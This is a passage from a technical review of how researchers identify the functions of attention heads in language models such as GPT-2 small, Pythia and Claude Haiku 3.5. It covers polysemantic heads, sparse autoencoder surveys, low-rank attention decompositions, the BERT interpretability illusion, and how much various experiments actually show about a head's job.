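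- *Acronyms*: the next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most attended token. For example, "MT" follows "Microsoft Test Manager (".
- *Greater-than*: the next token comes later in a sequence than an attended token but isn't its immediate successor, like "third" after "first".
- *Copying*: the next token is itself one of the five most attended tokens.

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. Tokens that fitted none of the four behaviours accounted for another 28.7%, and the other three behaviours made up the remaining third. Gould and colleagues found that succession was also the most common behaviour on tokens where this head supported the right answer more than any other head did, but copying was negligible there.

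So even a head with the model's clearest succession weights gets less than 40% of its measured benefit from succession. The figure is approximate because the categories depend on where the head attends and which token comes next, not on what the head writes. In a passage full of numbers, some cases will count as succession by chance. The percentages also leave out every token where the head made the prediction worse.

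The greater-than behaviour may be part of the same job as succession. The head's weights favour items that come after the successor over items that come before it, so "promotes later items in a sequence" would describe both behaviours. The head's acronym behaviour is better evidence that it is polysemantic, because acronyms have no obvious connection to counting.

This combination surprised Gould and colleagues. Research on toy models suggests that networks tend to combine tasks that rarely occur together, because such tasks seldom interfere. But "the First Limited Corporation" could be followed by either "Second" or "FLC", so the head may have to handle both tasks at once.

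### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues looked for heads with multiple jobs throughout GPT-2 small. For each layer, they joined the outputs of all 12 heads into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite it as a sum of a few *features*, each with its own direction. In most layers, 15 to 20 features were active at a typical token. Replacing a layer's original outputs with the reconstructed ones avoided 76% to 99% of the increase in loss caused by zero-ablating the layer.

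Because the long vector consists of 12 separate blocks, one for each head, every feature's direction does too. The length of a block indicates how much of the feature that head writes. For feature *i* and head *k*, the share is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

where *d* with two subscripts is the block of the feature's direction that belongs to one head. If all heads contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.08. The feature most closely tied to head 7.9 had a share of 0.49.

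For each of the 144 heads, the researchers took the ten features with the highest shares. An annotator read the passages where each feature was most active, looked at which tokens it promoted, and judged whether the ten features were related:

| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Exactly two groups | 4 | 2.7% |
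| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The figure would be about 85% if the eight heads that do a single job with one or two exceptions were also counted as having only one.

Some familiar heads are candidates for having a single job. All ten features of head 6.9 concern induction, and all of head 4.11's concern the previous token. Head 8.1 seems to copy prepositions, such as "with" and "from", that appeared earlier in the text, a behavior nobody had described before.

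Another candidate is head 1.5, which the annotator linked to "succession or pairs". According to the study of its QK matrix, this head attends from a word to other words of the same kind. That description is broader than the annotator's but compatible with it, because "Monday" and "Tuesday" are words of the same kind.

### The check on head 10.2

Features from an autoencoder might not reflect anything the model uses, so Kissane and colleagues tested head 10.2 without them. The head's features had suggested two behaviours. In a text with "Image 2/8" and later "Image 5/", the head promotes a second "8". It also promotes the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web links.

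The researchers wrote synthetic prompts for two tasks, copying a digit and producing random-looking characters, and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, ablating head 10.2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer. The tasks have little in common, so this is fairly convincing evidence that head 10.2 does two separate jobs.

Head 10.2 is also one of the backup name mover heads in the indirect-object circuit. Copying names and copying digits may be the same job, but completing web links would still be a separate job, so neither "backup name mover" nor the broader "copying head" would cover everything the head does.

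The check used synthetic prompts because natural text was harder to work with. For other heads, the researchers tried to collect OpenWebText passages that matched a suspected behaviour, and the results were messier. Their first descriptions of the behaviour were often too broad. For example, they searched for succession in general when a head handled only whole numbers, so the collection included many passages where the head did nothing.

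### What the 90% estimate depends on

Ten features are a small sample, and the share *h* only roughly indicates a head's most important effects. If one of a head's jobs dominates the top ten, the head may look monosemantic when it isn't. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat finding unrelated features as strong evidence that a head is polysemantic, but finding none as weak evidence that it is monosemantic, and they describe their estimate as a lower bound.

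The estimate is a lower bound only if the annotator's groupings are right. All ten features of head 5.10 promote words that fit the topic of the text. The annotator classed the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be a monosemantic "context" head. For head 8.1, the annotator counted different prepositions as one job. Grouping unrelated topics in the same way would give fewer polysemantic heads, while counting each preposition as a separate job would give more.

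The share also doesn't measure how often a feature is active or how much it lowers the loss. A head could do one job almost exclusively and still count as polysemantic because of two rare features. The 90% figure is therefore compatible with Olah's view that many heads might have one dominant job.

Words with several meanings can also make a head appear to do unrelated jobs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares how much a model's internal representations overlap for different pairs of words. In attention outputs, two uses of the same word in different senses overlapped more than two synonyms did, at every layer of all eight models tested. A head that is active on passages about both river banks and savings banks may therefore be responding to the word "bank", although an annotator could easily see two unrelated topics.

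### The indirect-object heads in the survey

The survey makes it possible to compare some of the labels from the indirect-object task with the features that the same heads write on web text. The annotator mostly didn't know which heads earlier researchers had studied. The features below come from the paper's list of notable heads and from the tests described above:

| Head | Class on the indirect-object task | Main features on web text |
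|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | variants of "of" |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | repeated tokens (8 of 10 features) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | previous token |
| 5.5 | Induction | induction |
| 6.9 | Induction | induction |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | reasons and justifications, such as "because" and "for which" |
| 9.9 | Name mover | copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | specific concepts, such as what someone does with their eyes |
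| 10.1 | Backup name mover | physical or spatial properties, such as "up" and "hard" |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | copying digits, completing web links |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | completing capital letters |

The labels for previous token heads, induction heads and head 9.9 still describe them well. Name moving seems to be common on web text. Kissane and colleagues found relatively many name-copying features among the first 30 random features they examined in late layers, and suggest that name moving might explain a surprisingly large part of what those layers do. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 contributed most to one such feature. Head 10.7 contributed most to a feature that suppresses words from the context.

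The labels for head 7.9 and the backup heads barely describe these features. The researchers suggest that some heads in the circuit showed no matching features because the indirect-object task isn't their main job. This explanation would make sense for the backup heads, since several of them contribute little on the templates unless someone ablates the name movers.

But the autoencoders may also have missed the relevant features. When the researchers ran the indirect-object task with reconstructed outputs, the reconstructions for layers 1 to 6 worked about as well as the originals, but those for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 had noticeable errors. Nearly all the heads whose labels fit badly are in the layers with noticeable errors. Kissane and colleagues suspect that late layers contain a separate feature for each name, and that many of these features are too rare for an autoencoder to learn.

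### The position signal from the induction heads

The layer 5 autoencoder was accurate enough to show how the induction heads encode the position of the first "John", a question Wang and colleagues had left open.

Kissane and colleagues zeroed the features in layer 5 one at a time. Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when zeroed. Two of them respond to a repeated token that first appeared before "and", and the third responds to one that first appeared after "and".

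To confirm this, the researchers kept the original sentence but replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a sentence that used another connecting word. This test gave 43% for "alongside", 47% for "with" and 35% for a comma. Because "with" and the comma are more ordinary but also had low results, the oddness of "alongside" is unlikely to be the main reason for its low figure. The highest figure was 68%, for "plus".

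Similar features in nearby layers respond to much more than names in a shop. One feature in layer 3, which contains duplicate token head 3.0, is active at "Flores" in an article that earlier had "and Flores drove to", and at "tablets" after an earlier "or tablet". Layer 6 has one feature for loosely repeated tokens that came before "and", and another only for names.

A single operation could explain much of the two jobs that the induction heads seem to do, which are promoting the word that came next last time and sending a position signal. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John", an induction head at the second "John" attends to the token after the first one, which is "and". If the head copies information about that token, it will promote "and" and also record that "John" came before "and". In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", it attends to "went", where the model may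 have stored the fact that the preceding name followed "and". Kissane and colleagues did not test this possible explanation.

S-inhibition head 8.6 passes a signal to name mover head 9.9. If "John" came after "and", the signal lowers 9.9's attention to the name after "and", which is the inhibition Wang and colleagues described. If "John" came before "and", the signal raises attention to the name after "and", which is now "Mary", so the S-inhibition head is partly boosting the right name. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in these attention scores over 100 prompts.

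### Functions spread across several heads

A polysemantic head is still reasonable to study if no other head does any of its jobs. The problem is more serious if several heads share a job and none performs it alone, which researchers call *attention superposition*. Ablating a single head would then be misleading on both templates and natural text, because it would reveal only part of the function.

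Toy models show how a head can end up with several jobs. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes small models that learn to solve regression tasks from examples in the prompt. When a model has four heads and two tasks, two heads handle each task, but with only three heads, all three contribute to both tasks. This fits Olah's expectation that the most important functions get their own heads when a model has enough heads, and that the remaining functions have to share.

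In January 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had built a model in which two heads shared five functions. This superposition depended on the OV matrices being sparse, with most entries zero. The researchers saw little sign of it when the matrices were dense.

A reader commenting on *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* objected that an algorithm that doesn't divide neatly into heads isn't necessarily a case of superposition, because the model may be using an algorithm that the researchers haven't understood.

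*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers preliminary evidence from a small trained model. On average, the heads in the model's second layer look interchangeable, and each puts about 80% of its attention on the correct token. But on individual sequences, their attention patterns can differ considerably, and their effects aren't simply additive. An average over many prompts would hide this division of labour.

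### Splitting attention layers into smaller units

If heads are the wrong unit, researchers need a better one. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained replacements for whole attention layers, which they call Lorsa. Each replacement contains thousands of small heads and learns to reproduce the original layer's output from its input. Only the most active units contribute at any token:

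| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Active units per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

An ordinary head can write many different vectors, but each Lorsa unit can only write more or less of one fixed direction. Its strength at position *i* is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w^T x_j)$$

where *A* contains the attention weights and *w* determines which information the unit reads. The sum shows which earlier tokens made the unit active. An autoencoder feature, by contrast, describes what the layer wrote, and researchers have to work out separately where the information came from.

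In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found smaller versions of several known heads, including name movers, successor heads and copy suppression heads. Many units perform induction. One predicts "you" when induction points to that word, and others handle surnames, abbreviations or Italian. The "you" unit corresponds about equally to two induction heads in the original model, 5.0 and 5.7. About 25% of units are spread over more than one original head.

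The 25% figure only partly supports the objection to studying heads. Most of the units don't appear to be spread across heads in this way, so a single head often contains a whole function, even if it also contains several others.

Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B shows how narrow the units can be. For "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the last position. One is active if the number is between 27 and 43, one if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and one if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. No single unit represents 36, so explaining the computation requires combining the units as well as listing them.

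He and colleagues also had a language model score how well it could explain Lorsa units and autoencoder features in Pythia-160M. Lorsa units scored better in 6 comparisons, worse in 3, and tied in 15. They are therefore about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features, and they also show where the model attends.

Lorsa units are not fully independent, because groups of them share a QK matrix. Giving each unit its own small matrix made the reconstruction much worse. In Pythia-160M, the 6,000 units in a layer have only 96 different QK matrices. Most units in the trained replacements are inactive, and the replacements leave errors similar to those of autoencoders on the same layers. Each replacement covers only one layer. Early attempts failed to find units that work together across layers the way previous token heads and induction heads do.

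The GPT-2 small survey found that about 90% of heads do more than one thing, and it describes many of those jobs. The 2025 paper also cites the survey, incorrectly, as a failure to interpret more than 90% of heads. A head with three recognisable jobs is harder to label than a head with one, but it can still be interpreted.

The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) still describes separating the functions within a head as an open problem. It also states that each head appears to perform more functions in larger models. The detailed studies of heads 1.4, 10.2 and 12.0 all use models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so they can't settle whether this is true.

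Smaller units still need to be tested on varied text. Lorsa's automated scores rely on the passages where a unit is most active, but the unit may do something different when it is only weakly active.

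## Which conclusions about a head's function the evidence supports

"Head 9.9 is a name mover" could mean that the head affects the answer on 15 sentence templates, or that it mostly copies names on any text. Several other claims fall between these two, and evidence for a weaker claim supports a stronger one only with an extra premise. The table lists six claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

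| Claim | Premise it needs | Test of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The head matters on these prompts, under this ablation and metric | The score reflects information the model lost, not chance or harm from the replacement output | Repeat with matched replacements and with random heads from the same layer |
| It performs a stated operation on these prompts | This operation, and not something else the head writes, produces the score | Change one part of the input at a time, and check where the head attends and what it writes |
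| It does so in other wordings | The operation doesn't depend on something that all the templates share | Vary the shared features one by one |
| It does so wherever the pattern occurs in real text | Real occurrences give the head the same information as the templates | Ablate the head at a random sample of occurrences, and compare with random heads |
| This operation is its main work | Everything else the head does adds up to less | Sample tokens regardless of pattern, and ablate everything except the operation |
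| Removing the head would harm little else | Its other effects are small on every kind of text that matters | Ablate the head everywhere, and report the damage outside the pattern for each kind of text |

### How each claim can fail

Even the claim that a head is important can be wrong. For example, zero ablation can make a head look important mainly because zeros are an unusual input for later layers.

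A head can also matter on a task without performing the operation in its label. In one task, the prompt states which object is in which box, and Llama-7B completes "Box F contains the". Researchers had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues checked each of these heads on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the right object on more than half of the examples, and the share for individual heads ranged from 2% to 90%. On 66% of the examples, the output of head 24.5 favoured a wrong object from the prompt over every other word. Some of these heads may help with the task in a way that "value fetcher" doesn't describe.

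Changing the wording can reveal an unsuspected condition, such as the position signal's dependence on the word "and", and so can changing the fillers. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to read years. The model splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. Individual examples suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried the years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Someone who tested 30 of these years at random would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing the cut-off.

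Earlier researchers called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head because of its role in the indirect-object task. When Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 examples of real text from the Pile, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Every position after the first has a previous token, so the head could have attended to one each time. The 42% rate still suggests a real tendency, but a much less regular one than the label implies.

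A head can reliably perform one operation and still do mostly other things. For example, succession accounted for only 38.2% of the measured benefit of the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B.

Removing a head with one main job can still harm the model's other behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head lowers the average loss by 0.05 nats, 90% of it through a single operation. Its other effects then account for 0.005 nats. Another head lowers the loss by only 0.001 nats, half of it through a single operation, so its other effects account for 0.0005 nats. Removing the second head does a tenth as much harm outside its main operation, even though it is less specialised.

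### One neuron in several collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how convincing a wrong description can be when all the examples come from one dataset. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn each of 624,712 sentences from four collections into a vector of 768 numbers, and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They then looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most.

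These were the top sentences for neuron 221 in three of the collections:

| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | A character takes out an object, such as a document or a business card |

Someone who saw only the Quora questions might have called this a song neuron, but with only the novels they would have chosen a completely different name, even though the model was the same.

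Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences to find out how common this is, without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The annotators also judged the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. Both found a pattern in 82% of these sets. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence that the neuron represents one.

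Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes:

- The collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The most extreme sentences in two separate regions need not have anything in common.
- BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often close neighbours, and they may share a topic for that reason alone.
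- People see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction, and another reported 1.6.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning, but most relationships between a neuron and a word in any one collection did not hold in all four. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four.

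### What carries over to attention heads

The BERT study looked only at which sentences activated a neuron and didn't ablate anything. Studies of templated prompts usually ablate heads, so their evidence that a head affects the answer is stronger. But their descriptions of what the head does could still be wrong because of the same illusion. In the indirect-object templates, a head that responds to names could behave the same way as one that responds to people, to words before "and", or to anything in a list of two.

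This mistake is easy to make with attention heads, partly because a head always attends to something. A researcher can take any dataset and find the token the head attends to most. The equivalent of Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions is a set of random heads examined in the same way on the same text. Their advice to test an interpretation on several datasets applies directly to heads.

A head is harder to summarise than a neuron, which has only one activation. A head in GPT-2 small can read from any earlier position and write a vector with 64 degrees of freedom, so descriptions of it based on two different datasets can differ and both be correct.

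Luger and colleagues conclude from earlier research and their own case studies that a head's behaviour on general text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They re-examined two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 already known from narrow tasks and reached opposite conclusions about them.

One was the head that reads years. Researchers had studied it because it helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It also joins the pieces of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which they varied most. Years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three plots, so the researchers are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated functions.

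The other head helps select the answer to multiple-choice questions. On general text, it also copies a sentiment label or part of a dialogue between two speakers. Its plots showed one continuous cloud. The researchers then examined the features that the head matches to determine where it attends. Features for different kinds of relevant content were nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. The head may therefore have a single function, copying whatever the model has marked as relevant to the next word.

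Luger and colleagues call their description of the head's function a best guess and aren't fully convinced by it. The description is too loose to check against every example, because it's hard to say what would count as a failure. "Marked as relevant" could fit almost any token that the head attends to. The line-width head is easier to judge, because it's usually obvious whether a token is part of a year.

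### What the evidence supports for four heads

Applying the six claims to four heads in GPT-2 small gives the following results:

| Head | Strongest well-supported claim | Evidence that would support more |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | It copies names on the original templates and on mild rewordings | Its effect on the loss at a random sample of places in real text where a name could come next |
| 10.7 | Copy suppression is its main work on OpenWebText | The cost of losing its other effects on particular kinds of text |
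| 5.1 | It does induction in real text in some places where a longer passage matches | How often it does so, and how much the predictions depend on it |
| 10.2 | It matters for copying digits and for completing web links on synthetic prompts | The same tests on real passages, and the share of its effect that comes from each job |

What we can conclude about head 9.9 depends on how we describe its operation, because on sentences that repeat both names, the name movers still copy names but are worse at picking out the indirect object. In Kissane and colleagues' survey, the head's features on web text were mostly about copying names, so it probably copies names there too. But features describe what the head writes, and the loss could still depend very little on the head if other heads write the same name.

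Copy suppression explains 82% of 10.7's direct effect on the average loss, so everything else the head writes directly to the output accounts for only about 0.002 nats on average. That small average hides larger effects in both directions, since copy suppression's share is only 45% when increases and decreases in loss can't cancel out. The average therefore doesn't show that removing the head would harm little apart from copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues also point out that the other negative head, 11.10, often takes over part of 10.7's function when they ablate 10.7, so the measured harm from removing 10.7 may be too low.

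The six claims don't have to be established in order, as head 5.1 shows. The evidence that it requires a longer match comes from real text, unlike the evidence for 10.2's digit copying. But Kissane and colleagues chose examples in which the head was already doing induction, so the experiment doesn't show how often the head does induction. It also measured attention, which alone doesn't establish that the head matters for the prediction.

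The evidence about head 10.2 is enough to reject a single narrow label, but identifying its main function would require measuring all its other functions too. The label "backup name mover" is especially doubtful as a general description. On the indirect-object templates, Wang and colleagues found that the head attends equally to both names and copies both, so it contributes little to the model's choice between them.

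### The case for narrow tasks

Wang and colleagues compare narrow tasks to model organisms, species such as fruit flies that biologists study closely to learn about others. They argue that a detailed account of one task in one model can reveal phenomena that occur much more widely.

This has turned out to be largely right. The indirect-object study unexpectedly found self-repair and heads that work against the right answer, and researchers later found both in other models and on ordinary text. For instance, McDougall and colleagues applied their weight-based test for copy suppression to GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that worked most strongly against the right answer on the indirect-object task in that model.

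Narrow tasks also allow controlled comparisons. Adding a sentence about Mary lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference, but the extra length could have been the cause. Wang and colleagues therefore used the same templates to add a sentence about John instead, and the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.64. The repetition of "Mary" is thus a much better explanation for the drop than the length. Such a comparison would be difficult on web text, where two passages rarely differ in only one name.

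Luger and colleagues needed controlled prompts to make sense of a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that mostly attends between places, people and teams. Its strongest examples from general text were confusing because it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. The researchers suspected that the head responds to things that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and state that all of them are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

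They then used this result to explain a puzzling example from real text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the names of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a", which can't be seen from the text alone, so the later head was again connecting two things that didn't match.

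Even so, many of the head's other examples didn't clearly fit the pattern. Some weren't about places, and others contained only places from the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what the head does with places. The 98% result is evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how much of the head's behavior it explains.

A biologist who finds a gene's function in a model organism such as the fly has good reason to look for the same function in humans, but still has to test for it there. Similarly, the indirect-object study gave researchers a reason to look for suppressing heads elsewhere, but it couldn't establish what head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does on other text. Finding that out took a separate study.

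Controlled comparisons also rule out only the explanations that researchers think to test. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences with longer openings. The logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the position signal didn't depend on where in the text the name appeared. They expected it to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John". Because all their templates contained "and", this comparison couldn't reveal that the signal depended on that word.

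McDougall and colleagues draw the more hopeful lesson from copy suppression that a component can appear to use an algorithm specific to one task while following a more general pattern. If this is common, a label from a narrow task is often a useful clue to a head's broader role. The label for head 10.7 was such a clue, but "backup name mover" would hardly have helped anyone find a role involving web links.

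### Published labels as ground truth

Some researchers now use AI agents to work out what heads do. One way to check an agent's descriptions is to compare them with published labels. Haklay and colleagues did this for six published circuits, using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent ran its own experiments on each component, and a second model, GPT-5, matched its descriptions to the published ones.

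The agent did fairly well, but Haklay and colleagues question whether the published labels are reliable enough to serve as ground truth. They found the problems with head 2.6 and the value fetchers by checking cases where the agent disagreed with the labels. An agent that correctly reports that 2.6 often attends elsewhere would score lower against those labels.

Agreement with a famous paper is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may have memorised the paper's findings. Without running any experiments, Claude could name most of the heads in the indirect-object circuit and describe their roles from memory. Memory didn't explain the whole result, since the agent's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of its experimental data with shuffled values.

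In one run, the agent hypothesized that head 9.9 promotes the human recipient of an action after a verb and the word "to", which is a narrower function than copying names. Both this description and "name mover" fit nearly all the templates, so the templates can't show which is better on other text.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't use labels. They exchange the QK matrices of two heads, and separately the OV matrices, and measure how much the model's predictions change. If two heads have the same function, exchanging them should make little difference. They then score each set of groups from −1 to 1 by how well it keeps interchangeable heads together. The published groups for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, and random groups scored −0.28. For the Colored Objects task, the published groups scored only 0.02.

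This is decent evidence that the indirect-object classes reflect real similarities between heads. But the researchers measured the changes on 40 prompts from each task, so two heads that are interchangeable on those prompts could still do different things on a news article. Running the same exchange on naturally occurring text would test that.

### Low importance on a corpus

A small change in corpus loss after ablating a head also doesn't show that the head is dispensable, because the behaviour it supports may be rare in that corpus. None of the top examples for the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 were multiple-choice questions, which make up a small share of general text. Those examples alone would have given little reason to expect that removing the head could affect exam scores.

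Self-repair can also hide a head's contribution, so a score near zero supports only the claim that the model can do without that head while the other heads still work.

The right corpus depends on the question. OpenWebText imitates the text that GPT-2 was trained on, so it is sensible for studying how a head contributed to the model's training loss. It is less suitable for deciding which heads a company can remove from a model that it uses only for code. A company that measured head importance on Wikipedia text might remove head 16.25 from Llama 2-7B, although that head matters for code.

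### Frequency, loss and consequence

A head's "main" job could be the one it does most often, the one that lowers the loss most or the one whose failure would do the most damage. These can be three different jobs. Here is an example with invented numbers for a head with three jobs, measured over 100,000 tokens:

| Job | Tokens where the head does it | Total reduction in loss | Mistakes avoided | Cost of each mistake | Total cost avoided |
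|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing web links | 500 | 10 nats | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying digits | 50 | 25 nats | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Copying names | 20 | 8 nats | 5 | 20 | 100 |

The head's main job is completing links if jobs are ranked by frequency, copying digits if they are ranked by effect on loss, and copying names if they are ranked by the consequences of an error. The ranking by consequences assumes a use in which a wrong name is serious, such as writing medical letters. In a program that adds up invoices, a wrong digit might be far more serious than a wrong name, and copying digits would then be the main job by consequences as well as by loss.

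Head 1.4 in the four-layer model is a similar case. It most often attends to the last few tokens, but on templates, ablating its attention to a bigger indentation did much more damage. We can't tell which behaviour lowers the total loss more without knowing how often each one affects a prediction in real code.

The frequency of a function is the best guide to what a head is probably doing at a random token. The function's effect on loss better explains why training produced the head, because training minimises loss. The function's consequences matter most to someone who wants to remove the head or rely on it, but they can't be measured from a corpus because they depend on how people use the model.

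The choice of measure affects even the best-supported conclusion about the four heads. Copy suppression is clearly the main function of head 10.7 when measured by net effect on loss, but less clearly when measured by the total size of the changes in loss, whether they help or hurt. Whether it is the head's most frequent function is unknown, because the researchers counted cases of copy suppression only among the tokens where the head had its greatest effect.
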